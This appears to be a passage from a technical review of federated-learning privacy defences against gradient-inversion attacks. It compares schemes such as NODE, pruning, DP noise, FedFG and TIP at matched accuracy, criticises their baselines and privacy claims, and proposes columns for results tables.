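| Scheme | Test accuracy | Mean SSIM | Highest SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.21% | 0.546 | 0.987 |
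| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.30% | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| Pruning, 90% removed | 89.66% | 0.220 | 0.851 |
| Dual gradient pruning | 89.50% | 0.205 | 0.808 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.31% | 0.062 | 0.156 |
| Soteria | 89.20% | 0.250 | 0.412 |
| Gradient dropout, 0.3 | 87.84% | 0.156 | 0.220 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 87.09% | 0.455 | 0.944 |
| Noise, 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.174 | 0.293 |
| Outpost | 61.68% | 0.240 | 0.940 |

Pruning and noise of 0.004 have similar mean scores, but the noisy model is 4.6 points less accurate, so this is not a comparison at matched accuracy. The closest match in accuracy that includes noise is gradient dropout (87.84%) and noise of 0.001 (87.09%). Their highest SSIMs are 0.22 for dropout and 0.94 for noise. At a target of 89%, NODE leaks least, and neither noise setting reaches the target.

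The noise baseline looks poorly tuned. On chest X-rays, noise of 0.001 cut accuracy from 91.2% to 85.2%, but four times as much noise cut it only to 85.0%. If noise had caused the first drop, quadrupling it should have lowered accuracy much further. Clipping or an unsuitable learning rate is a more likely cause. Ren and Zhang don't report a clipping length or an ε for these runs, and they describe a single learning-rate schedule for all the schemes.

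The perpendicular noise may also contribute little to NODE's lead. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and in that many dimensions a random vector is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient. NODE is therefore nearly the same as ordinary Gaussian noise whose length stays at a fixed multiple of the gradient's, about ten at α = 0.1. A fair comparison would use ordinary noise scaled in the same way, which Ren and Zhang did not test. Their proof that NODE has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD assumes that no record's gradient exceeds a fixed multiple of the average gradient. That assumption can fail late in training, because the average can shrink towards zero while single records keep large gradients.

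Ren and Zhang also describe no attacks adapted to the defences. An attacker who knows α also knows the true gradient's exact length and its angle to the shared one, and could reject every candidate image whose gradient does not match both. They report that the published version of CENSOR, a rival scheme, contains an error that leaves its gradients partly aligned with the true ones, and that training may fail once the error is corrected. CENSOR might then be unable to reach any useful target accuracy.

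*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) keeps the first layers of the network private and shares a classifier plus a generator that imitates the private features. The paper compares reconstructions on one MNIST digit, one Fashion-MNIST image and two CIFAR-10 images. Its DP baselines add noise with a variance of 0.1 or 0.001 (standard deviations of about 0.32 and 0.03). The accuracy tables measure resistance to malicious participants who try to ruin the model, so they omit these baselines. In those tables, ε is the share of malicious participants.

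DPR-PPFL is the only privacy scheme besides FedFG that appears in both parts of the paper. On MNIST, with 30% of participants reversing the sign of their updates, DPR-PPFL reached 94.2% accuracy and FedFG reached 94.7%. The accuracies nearly match, but the only evidence on leakage for MNIST is the reconstruction of a single digit, which is blurred for DPR-PPFL and close to noise for FedFG.

Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, add noise only to the fine detail of the 10% of convolutional channels that matter most to the classification. They set ε to 5 for each participant in each round, but no finite ε applies, because participants upload the other 90% of channels and the final layer without noise. Even the stated budgets add up to 500 for a typical participant, who takes part in 100 of the 1,000 rounds because each round includes 10 of the 100 participants.

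Wang and Su average their leakage scores over ten images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the GIFD attack scored 20.4 decibels with no protection, 10.3 against the DP baseline and 11.2 against TIP. A uniform grey image can score 14, so the attack probably failed against both. Wang and Su plot higher accuracy for TIP than for DP but don't give the numbers. A matched comparison would require lowering the DP noise until the two accuracy curves met, then repeating the attacks.

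### What a results table should contain

A results table with the columns listed here would let readers check whether accuracies match. The entries come from two of the experiments above and show how much each experiment leaves unresolved. They are not a comparison of the two schemes, because the schemes faced different attackers.

| Column | DP-SGD at 88%, Aerni and colleagues | Noise of 0.004, Ren and Zhang |
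|---|---|---|
| Settings | σ = 0.2, C = 1, batch 2,048, 200 epochs | Noise 0.004, batch 16, clipping length not given |
| Tuning | Most private setting above 88% accuracy | Two noise levels |
| Test accuracy and spread | 88.29% ± 0.03, 64 models | 85.06% ± 0.26, number of runs not given |
| Undefended accuracy | 94.10% | 91.21% |
| ε, δ and unit protected | 3,558, 10⁻⁵, one image | Not given |
| What the attacker sees | The finished model | The shared gradient |
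| Attack batch | Does not apply | Not given |
| Strongest attack | LiRA, best of three kinds of canary | CI-Net |
| Worst reconstruction score | Not tested | SSIM 0.293 |
| Score of a useless image | Not tested | Not given |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR on canaries | 2.7% | Not tested |
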